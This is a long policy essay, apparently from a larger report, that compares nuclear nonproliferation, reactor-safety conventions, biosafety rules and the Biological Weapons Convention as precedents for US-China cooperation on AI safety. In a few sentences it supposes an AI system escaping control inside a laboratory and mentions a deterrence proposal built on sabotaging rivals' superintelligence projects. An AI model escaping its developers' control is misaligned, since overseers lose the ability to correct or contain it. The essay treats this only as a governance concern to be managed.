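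The main obstacle to a nonproliferation treaty between Washington and Moscow was the Multilateral Force, an American plan for NATO allies to share a nuclear-armed fleet. Moscow feared that it would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. In late 1964 Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, warned that the Soviet Union would regard the fleet as a hostile act, according to the declassified history of the Johnson years by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025). The agency's director, William Foster, cautioned that Washington might lose both the fleet and the treaty if it waited for the allies to decide. He proposed telling the Soviets privately that the United States would not press its allies to join.

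The United States eventually gave up the fleet, and the two sides agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to anyone. Giving up the fleet was a real concession, but it concerned who would control nuclear weapons, which was the subject of the treaty. The two sides did not have to settle their disputes over Berlin or Vietnam to reach the agreement.

The United States began bombing North Vietnam in March 1965, and Soviet-supplied missiles were soon shooting down American aircraft. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought that the war had "less direct effect" on arms control than people might have supposed, probably because it did not involve nuclear weapons. The agency ran the American side of the talks, so it had some reason to stress how well they survived. But its history also records that the Soviets accused Washington of breaking a tacit understanding on military budgets,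 and that China gave the war as a reason for not pursuing arms control in its talks with the Americans.

President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Within days, NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Draft* reported that their governments had a draft nonproliferation treaty without an inspection clause. On 24 August the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva. Both drafts left Article III, on inspection, blank, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*.

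The blank article concerned allies as much as rivals. West Germany, Italy and four other members of Euratom, the European atomic community, already shared an inspectorate. Euratom owned all the fissile material for peaceful use in its members' territory, and four of its facilities were closed even to officials of the host countries, according to a history released by the U.S. Department of State (2018). Foster told the Soviets that the IAEA would therefore need an agreement with Euratom itself. The final treaty lets states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group.

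The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Seven weeks later, Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia. President Johnson shelved the missile-limitation talks he had been about to announce, and the dispute over the invasion delayed the Senate's approval of the treaty until March 1969. The treaty still entered into force in 1970.

### What the treaty traded

The NPT sorts its members by a date. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and all others do not. There are three main parts to the bargain:

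- **Nonproliferation.** The nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others make them. The other members promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.
- **Peaceful use.** All members keep the right to civil nuclear energy, and those able to do so promise to share equipment, materials and knowledge.
- **Disarmament.** All members promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

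This is issue linkage, since one group of states accepts inspection and forgoes nuclear weapons in return for technology and a promise about other countries' arsenals. Johnson (1967) acknowledged the inequality in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, saying that the issue was no longer whether some nations had nuclear weapons while others did not, but whether they could keep a bad situation from becoming worse.

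The other states demanded concessions in return. The August draft mentioned ending the arms race only as a hope in its preamble, which was not binding. Mexico wanted such commitments in the body of the treaty, and Romania wanted a separate article committing the nuclear powers to specific steps. Brazil wanted the right to develop nuclear explosives for civil purposes, such as digging canals. The final text required negotiations on disarmament but set no deadline. India insisted that the treaty also stop the nuclear powers from making more weapons, and when it did not, India stayed out.

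The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency records that from 1965 both superpowers opposed calls from many nonaligned states to tie the NPT to other measures, such as a test ban. Keeping the treaty separate therefore worked fairly well between the two rivals, who both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, while linking it to other measures brought in the countries that had to give something up. Advocates of separate AI safety standards can cite the NPT for agreements between rivals, but it is a poor precedent for expecting India, Brazil or the Gulf states to accept AI limits without getting something in return.

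Sharing the technology also carried a risk that chip exporters face today, that civilian exports could be turned to military use. Before the NPT, Canada had given India a research reactor for peaceful use, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion in 1974. Supplier countries responded by agreeing on common export controls, which many developing countries saw as a retreat from the promise to share.

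### How safeguards work

The IAEA tracks nuclear material to check whether countries are keeping their promise not to make weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be weighed.

A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons begins by signing a safeguards agreement, declaring all its nuclear material and giving the IAEA the design of each plant that handles it. It must also run a national accounting system and report changes.

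Accounting then works much like a bank reconciliation. Operators divide their plants into areas, measure what enters and leaves each one, and periodically count what is there. The gap between the books and the count is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left, so if the count is 88 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, or the scales and chemical tests may be slightly off.

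The IAEA decides how large a gap matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). These figures allow for losses in manufacture and are not minimums. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium, which a state could quickly turn into a weapon, and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

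Accounting for nuclear material is harder at large plants. If a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Inspectors therefore take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits rather than relying on the plant's records. The IAEA has about 350 inspectors, according to Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

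When IAEA inspectors find a problem, they report it through the director general to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states, 13 chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected for two years (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the IAEA, can impose sanctions or authorise force.

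The Security Council's five permanent members are also the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and each can veto action against itself or an ally. Baruch's plan would have removed that protection. The NPT also doesn't require the five to accept safeguards, although all have volunteered some civil facilities. An "IAEA for AI" meant to check the United States and China would therefore have to do something that the IAEA does not do to its most powerful members.

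Ordinary safeguards can also miss undeclared work, because they mainly check what a state has declared. After Iraq exposed this weakness, the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that adopt it must also report on activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research without nuclear material and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, but about 140 states have brought it into force.

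### The record

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than officials feared in the 1960s. Of McNamara's eight candidates, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built a bomb. China, India and Israel built bombs and still have them, while South Africa built six and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. The treaty was only one reason for this. American alliances gave Japan and West Germany another way to feel safe, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea hard to abandon their programmes.

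Several other states gave up weapons or programmes as part of wider deals. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia in the 1990s, and Ukraine received security assurances, compensation and reactor fuel in return. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003 and won relief from sanctions. Linking disarmament to other benefits helped in both cases, but other governments will have noticed that Russia later broke its assurances to Ukraine by invading, and that rebels overthrew Libya's ruler with NATO's help in 2011.

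The failures happened at different stages of the safeguards process. Iraq evaded safeguards at the declaration stage. Inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre in the 1980s while Iraqi scientists worked on an undeclared enrichment programme in other buildings on the site. The programme's full extent became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

In 1992, inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, threatened to leave the treaty, and left in 2003. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon. Better measurement would not have solved this, because the inspectors had already found the discrepancy and the Council's members disagreed about what to do.

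Iran's case shows how keeping nuclear negotiations separate from other disputes can make an agreement both possible and fragile. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Sanctions and long negotiations led to a 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear work in exchange for sanctions relief. Negotiators kept missiles and regional conflicts out of the deal. Wasil and colleagues list those omissions among the Trump administration's reasons for withdrawing in 2018, when the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then reduced its compliance. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. American and Israeli efforts to destroy the programme or coerce Iran into giving it up have not succeeded so far, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the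 University of Pennsylvania.

The superpowers' limits on their own arsenals came after the NPT and relied on much more intrusive checks. The first START treaty allowed each side to station inspectors permanently at some of the other's missile plants. New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and used periodic inspections and data exchanges.

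The United States and Russia kept New START separate from their other disputes until the war in Ukraine. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, with President Putin citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House blames this on the war and American worries about China's growing arsenal, and doubts that a model made for two superpowers can work for three.

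In May 2026 the NPT's review conference also ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The treaty stays in force, and failed conferences are a poor measure of whether states are building bombs. But they do show how dissatisfied members are with the treaty's terms, particularly on disarmament. The Quincy Institute argues that nonproliferation stops making progress without leadership from the United States, Russia and China.

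### Did agreement need mutual vulnerability?

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argue that the NPT became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to limit the further spread of nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. They think Moscow had rejected the earlier Baruch Plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. On this account, the NPT gives little reason to expect an AI agreement soon. The RAND researchers expect no similar basis for a multilateral one until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" means.

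The Baruch Plan failed while the United States had a nuclear monopoly. The hotline and the partial test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the NPT came later in the decade. This order fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that the weaker side in a race has less reason to pause.

But the IAEA does not fit a general version of the thesis well. The superpowers agreed on its statute in 1956, before the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the United States. Soviet bombers could already do some damage there, but the two sides were far from equally vulnerable. They could agree because the agency required so little of them.

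Even for the NPT, vulnerability may not have been the main cause. China's test and the prospect of a West German bomb gave Moscow and Washington good reasons to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, however vulnerable the two were to each other. The superpowers were also unequal in the mid-1960s. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency noted in 1965 that equal percentage cuts would favour the United States, and that Moscow would have to admit its inferiority by declaring its forces. This inequality hindered limits on the superpowers' own arsenals but did not prevent a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries.

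The Baruch Plan is also weak evidence for the thesis, because Stalin wanted a bomb whatever terms he was offered. There was only one Cold War, so nobody can test what would have happened in 1946 with a fairer plan or in 1968 without the missiles. The thesis is most convincing for arms control, where a state that is ahead gives up an advantage and a state that is behind may lock in its weakness. It is less convincing for nonproliferation, and it hardly applies to agreements that limit neither side.

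Some authors look for an AI equivalent of mutual vulnerability. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power's ability to sabotage the other's attempts at superintelligence would deter those attempts. A shared fear of losing control might deter them without sabotage. But nuclear leaders had seen Hiroshima, while AI has had no comparable event and experts still disagree about how likely one is.

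### Reactor safety after Chernobyl

Agreement on reactor safety came much faster. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout and Sweden asked for an explanation. But in August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna an unexpectedly detailed account of the accident.

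On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and a companion convention on emergency assistance. Under the notification convention, a state must promptly tell the IAEA and countries at risk about an accident that could spread dangerous radioactivity across a border, and give the time, the place and the likely release. It took effect on 27 October, two weeks after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree on nuclear arms at their Reykjavik summit.

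The shock of Chernobyl explains much of this speed, but preparation also helped. The year before, IAEA experts had written voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents, which gave the negotiators a starting point. The negotiators also kept the duty narrow, so that it covers accidents at reactors and other nuclear facilities but leaves notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons voluntary. Giving a warning also embarrasses a government somewhat but gives its rival little military advantage.

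The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land and leaves each state responsible for the plants on its territory. Members must check the safety of their plants, prepare for emergencies and have a regulator that is effectively separate from the bodies promoting nuclear power. Every three years they submit national reports, send one another written questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting. The convention has no penalties or compulsory inspections.

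Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety has clear limits. Japan belonged to the convention from the start, yet its nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011. Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have pushed members to upgrade old reactors. Despite their rivalry, the United States and Russia both opposed it, and in 2015 members adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

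Notification also depends on states being honest. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and the measurements pointed to the southern Urals. Russia denied any accident there. The convention could not force Russia to admit one, but neighbouring countries knew from the monitoring that radioactive material had leaked.

War can also disrupt this cooperation. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, and that August Russia blocked the NPT review conference's final document over passages about the plant. Reactor safety had been easy to separate from rivalry mainly because neither side was fighting over a reactor.

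### Which track do AI safety standards resemble?

Most of what the United States and China have discussed so far resembles cooperation on reactor safety. The incident channel of September 2026 has the same basic purpose as the 1986 notification convention, and Sheehan's "safety in parallel" would leave each government in charge of safety at home, much as the 1994 convention does. Better tests, like safer reactors, benefit a country whatever its rival does, so none of this would require the two powers to become equally vulnerable first.

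Hatz finds that researchers who draw on nuclear safety regulation are fairly optimistic about applying it to AI within countries. One idea they borrow is "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that risks are below a set threshold before going ahead. Two governments could compare how they apply such a rule even if their thresholds differ.

Reactor safety is still an easier subject for rivals to agree on than AI safety. Like airliner safety, it had little bearing on the balance of power, whereas the United States and China are competing over frontier AI. Engineers also understood reactors far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model. Sweden learned of the Chernobyl accident by detecting its fallout, but an AI system that escaped control inside a Chinese or American laboratory might leave nothing for foreign sensors to detect. Nuclear safety work was harder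 to share when it was closely related to weapons, as with devices to prevent their unauthorised use.

A protocol to keep the most capable models from terrorists, such as the one Bessent announced in May 2026, has more in common with the NPT. The two powers would be acting together against third parties, as the superpowers were when they managed to set other disputes aside. But anyone can copy a published model, whereas plutonium has to be produced or obtained from a supplier. Vermeer (2024) suggests in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that a nuclear-style regime may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical parts that someone can monitor. Leading models fit this description while developers are training them on thousands of chips, but they fit it much less well once their weights are public.

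AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. That is a fair criticism of copying the whole NPT, but it has less force against borrowing the notification convention, which is itself a practical rule for one sector. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* finds more lessons in arms control, including how expert communities supplied the knowledge behind safeguards.

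A limit on how much compute the United States and China may use, or on how capable their models may become, would be an arms control measure like START, and each side would want to inspect the other. Calling the limit a safety standard would not make it as easy to agree on as the reactor conventions, which require no inspections and restrict neither side's weapons.

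## What do biosafety and biological weapons agreements show?

Biological agreements range as widely as nuclear ones, from engineering advice to arms control. The four instruments that writers on AI often call a single "biosafety regime" differ in membership, legal force and track record. They are the containment rules for laboratories, the Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms, the International Health Regulations on disease outbreaks, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Only the convention deals with weapons, and it has no inspectors.

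### Laboratory containment

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes protect their staff and neighbours through equipment, building design and procedure. Since the 1980s, American guidance has sorted these precautions into four biosafety levels, and the World Health Organization (WHO) long used a similar scheme. At level 1, where students might grow harmless bacteria, an open bench and hand-washing are enough. Level 2 adds restricted access, and staff use cabinets that draw air away from them for tasks that cause splashes or droplets. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Air must flow into the laboratory so that contaminated air cannot drift into the corridor. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

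The WHO's laboratory biosafety manual also sorted microbes into four risk groups, and many laboratories matched the numbers, so that a group 3 microbe meant a level 3 laboratory. The fourth edition, from 2020, abandons this shortcut. Each laboratory should assess how likely an accident is and how much harm would follow, which depends on the procedure and the staff as well as the microbe. For example, growing large volumes of a bacterium is riskier than testing a patient's sample for it. Most work then has to meet only a set of core requirements, some needs heightened controls, and very little needs maximum containment. One aim was to spare poorer countries from building expensive facilities that they could not maintain.

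The manual is not binding, and the United States and China both still use four numbered levels. Containment rules, like reactor safety rules, spread easily between rivals, but help with laboratories can also have military uses. France helped China build its level 4 laboratory in Wuhan under a 2004 agreement, despite worries among French security officials that the know-how might serve a weapons programme.

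Good rules also don't guarantee good practice. In 2004, workers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, apparently from virus that colleagues had failed to inactivate before taking it out of high containment. The outbreak infected nine people and killed one.

### Consent for modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety uses "biosafety" for a different problem, the harm that living genetically modified organisms might do to biodiversity in another country. Governments adopted the protocol in January 2000, and it took effect in September 2003.

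Its main tool is "advance informed agreement". Before the first shipment of a modified organism intended for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, the importing country must receive a written notification describing the organism. The country has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and normally 270 days to make a decision based on a risk assessment. It can approve the import, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for more information. Silence does not count as consent, and the country may refuse even when the science is uncertain.

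Grain for food, animal feed or processing gets much lighter treatment, although it makes up most of the trade. A government that approves such a crop for domestic use must publish the decision in an online clearing house within 15 days, and importers then apply their own laws. The big grain exporters, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, had fought for such an exception, and the dispute was one reason an earlier round of talks failed in 1999.

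More than 170 states, including China, have joined the protocol, but the United States has not. When the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a World Trade Organization case against Europe's slow approval of genetically modified crops, Europe cited the protocol in its defence. In 2006 the panel declined to apply it because the three countries were not parties to it.

This is a poor precedent for separation, since the safety rule is a condition on trade. An AI version that required developers to get a foreign government's consent before offering a model in its country would lead to the same disputes. It would also do little to control open-weight models, which can be downloaded across borders.

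### The duty to report outbreaks

The International Health Regulations are the nearest thing in biology to an early-warning system. The current text dates from 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and covers nearly every state. When national officials learn of a worrying event, they have 48 hours to assess it using four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
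- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment, which may be long after the first patient falls ill. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, even a single case must always be reported. The WHO can also act on reports from the press, scientists or other governments and ask the country concerned to verify them within 24 hours. It has no power to punish a government that stays silent or to send in a team uninvited.

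COVID-19 tested these rules. On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan posted a public notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases, and the WHO's office in China found it online. The WHO asked for verification on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus within days, but no genome was public until a team in Shanghai released one without official permission on 11 January. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was passing between people until 20 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its advisory committee split on the question. An independent panel later concluded that the declaration could have come sooner, and that many governments then did too little in February.

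Part of the delay happened inside China, where police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues. A duty between governments is of limited use if local officials punish the people who have the information. This would matter for AI too, because engineers would probably be the first to notice a dangerous incident, and their company would have reasons to keep it quiet.

Honest reporting can also hurt the country that does it. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly announced the Omicron variant of Covid, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations discourage needless restrictions but cannot prevent them. A government that reported an AI accident to a rival might likewise face new export controls, so a duty to report works better when the two sides have some understanding about how the recipient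 will respond.

WHO members strengthened the regulations in 2024 by adding a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the changes, and it left the WHO in January 2026.

A separate Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, was adopted on 20 May 2025. It is not yet in force because countries still have to agree on an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous microbes and their genetic sequences, and would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. This issue linkage is deliberate, and the negotiations have been slow. On 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave the negotiators another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In July the African states and the European Union proposed competing plans. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and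 binding contracts, but they differ on who should hold the samples and data, and on when a company's duty to share benefits begins.

The September talks covered matters as basic as what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". They ended without consensus, though delegates told Ramakrishnan that positions were converging (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November the negotiators again promised to finish by May 2027.

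The main division is between countries that may supply the pathogens and countries with the drug companies. US-China rivalry has little to do with it. African governments had to wait for COVID-19 vaccines, so they have good reason to insist on linking pathogen sharing to vaccine access. Anyone planning a worldwide AI agreement should allow for a similar delay.

### A weapons ban without inspections

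The Biological Weapons Convention exists because negotiators separated biological weapons from chemical ones. In the 1960s, disarmament talks treated the two together and made little progress, partly because armies valued chemical weapons and a ban on them would have needed inspections. In 1968, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. President Nixon unilaterally renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, since they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union opposed separate negotiations until March 1971. That August, the two superpowers submitted separate but identical drafts, as they had for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

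The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers pathogens that nobody had imagined in 1972, including any that an AI model might design. The drawback is that growing the same bacterium in the same tank can be legal or illegal, depending on whether it is meant for a vaccine or a weapon.

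A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Members have been expected to file annual reports on their laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants since 1987, but many do not. The convention's support unit had three full-time staff when Wasil and colleagues described it in 2024, while the International Atomic Energy Agency has hundreds of inspectors.

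The Soviet Union, one of the three governments keeping the convention's official records, was cheating before the treaty took effect. Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian front, ran a secret weapons programme from 1973 to 1991 and had over 50,000 staff, according to Wasil and colleagues. It stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

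One clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found the story plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, reached the United States in 1992.

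Alibek later wrote that he had long believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured several of their sites in December 1991 and saw no evidence of it. His account suggests that verification, usually discussed as a way to catch cheats, also matters for honest states, because without it the United States had no convincing way to show a suspicious rival that it had ended its biological weapons program.

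In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to inspect one another's biological sites, but the visits petered out within a few years as the sides argued over access to military laboratories and private companies. In Iraq, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere after the Gulf War. They found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrient mix used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons. So inspectors can find a biological programme, but these inspectors were working in a defeated country, with powers that neither the United States nor Russia would have granted them at home.

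#### The protocol of 2001

During the 1990s the convention's members negotiated a binding protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, and the talks ended. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons for the rejection. An American ambassador, Mahley, objected that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", and the Americans also feared that the checks would expose proprietary information. These reasons seem to conflict, since the first implies that the checks were too weak and the second that they were too intrusive.

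Both objections can be right at once, since an inspector may learn a drug company's secrets and still miss a weapons laboratory across town. Similarly, an AI inspection could easily expose the design of a valuable model and miss a second one in another data centre.

#### The talks in late 2026

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on these meetings for two decades, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that delegations had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of August 2026. That figure overstates the progress, because the rest includes most of the hard questions, and all the agreed passages lapse if the group doesn't adopt the whole document. The group works by consensus, so any one delegation can block the report.

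The open questions included whether any future verification could be legally binding and how to handle export restrictions, which delegations have argued about for decades. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains, some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse transfers that might help someone make a weapon.

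Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, but the United States was also difficult. In September 2025 Donald Trump had told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system" (Fluegel, 2025). The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* noted that this seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification measures. Eleven months after Trump's statement, the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

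A small dispute over the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines bears directly on the case for separation. Chinese and American experts at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University had written this voluntary code of conduct for scientists together, but their governments could not agree on how the draft should refer to it. According to CBW Events, the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned the guidelines. China had earlier wanted members to "endorse" them and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

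Linkage between issues also holds up these talks. The draft would create one body to give scientific advice and another to promote peaceful cooperation, and negotiators rearranged the text so that the two mirror each other. Guthrie heard some delegates wonder whether another forum might work better. He suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession. Because it has no clause on peaceful cooperation, negotiators would not have to balance one new body against the other.

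UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the last session as 7–11 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates on the opening day that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science. The group's report goes to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

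### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication is the best biological example of rivals cooperating. In 1958, soon after the Soviet Union returned to the WHO from a long boycott, its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed ridding the world of the disease. The WHO agreed the next year but did little until 1967, when smallpox was still killing around two million people a year. It then began an intensified campaign under an American, Donald Henderson.

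The Soviet Union gave well over a billion doses of freeze-dried smallpox vaccine, which survived tropical heat. The United States provided money and epidemiologists, above all in West and Central Africa, and an American company supplied a two-pronged needle that let each batch of vaccine reach about four times as many people. Field teams learned to trace each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, which worked better than trying to vaccinate everyone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, less than five months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

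The smallpox campaign was kept apart from the rivalry in nearly every sense. The subject was narrow, the forum was technical, doctors did the work, and neither side asked for anything in return. It was also unusually easy to keep apart. Both countries had already eliminated smallpox at home and wanted to stop paying for protection against imported cases. Neither had to give up a weapon or let the other inspect a secret site. The commissions the WHO sent to confirm that the disease had gone were looking for patients, who had no reason to hide from doctors offering rewards for reports of cases.

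Cooperation on smallpox also did not stop the Soviet military from working on the virus. As countries ended routine vaccination, immunity fell worldwide, and the smallpox in Biopreparat's stockpile became more dangerous. An AI safety agreement could have a similar side effect if it led most states to drop a defence while one state secretly prepared to exploit its absence.

The known remaining samples of the smallpox virus are held in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO teams have periodically inspected both for biosafety. The two countries have therefore accepted foreign inspectors at sensitive biological sites, but only at sites they had already declared, and the inspectors were checking for accident risks rather than weapons work.

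### What AI companies have borrowed

AI developers have borrowed most from laboratory containment. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy with "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels. Each level paired dangerous abilities with safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Level 1 was for systems with no real potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 was for the chatbots of the time. Level 3 would apply to models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. Anthropic left the rules for higher levels until later. It first applied the level 3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable schemes under other names.

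The comparison is weakest at classification. Biologists usually know a good deal about a microbe before they decide where to handle it. An AI developer generally has to train a model before testing what it can do, so a dangerous model may already exist when the developer chooses its precautions. Containment also differs, because a level 4 laboratory tries to let nothing out, while an AI company makes its money by giving millions of people access to its models.

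Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, in a change that resembles the WHO's move away from fixed levels. The new version puts less weight on numbered safety levels and more on regular risk reports, which describe what the models can do, what could go wrong and how the safeguards address it. This is more sensible than treating danger as if it fell into four distinct levels, but it also gives the company more discretion and makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken its own rule.

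Anthropic also dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. Hospital laboratories seldom face this problem, because they do not lose patients to less careful rivals. Biologists adopted containment levels without a treaty, but AI developers may need an agreement with their competitors to keep following similar standards once doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

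### A pathogen or a missile?

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that a nuclear-style hotline fits only part of the AI problem. Officials often model an AI agreement on the hotline that linked Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. Unlike most AI risk, however, nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, sit in known places and are controlled through chains of command. Yang's main evidence is how quickly models spread. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. American firms use them too. Yang would prefer a real early-warning system to the new incident channel, which so far amounts to an open line between Treasury Secretary Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier.

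The comparison is a good one for models already in circulation, because copies spread through ordinary users in many countries and trouble may start far from either capital. The history of the health regulations also strengthens Yang's point about relying on a line between two officials. The WHO first learned of the new disease in December 2019 from a website, before any formal notification from the Chinese government. A useful AI warning system would need the same freedom to collect reports from security researchers, companies that host models, and anyone else who notices something odd.

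But disease outbreaks may be easier to detect than harm from AI. Patients go to hospitals whatever their government would prefer, and a laboratory can sequence the pathogen that made them ill. Harm from an AI system may look like ordinary hacking or fraud, and there may be no sample to test. Anyone building an early-warning system for AI would first have to work out which signs indicate that an AI system has caused harm.

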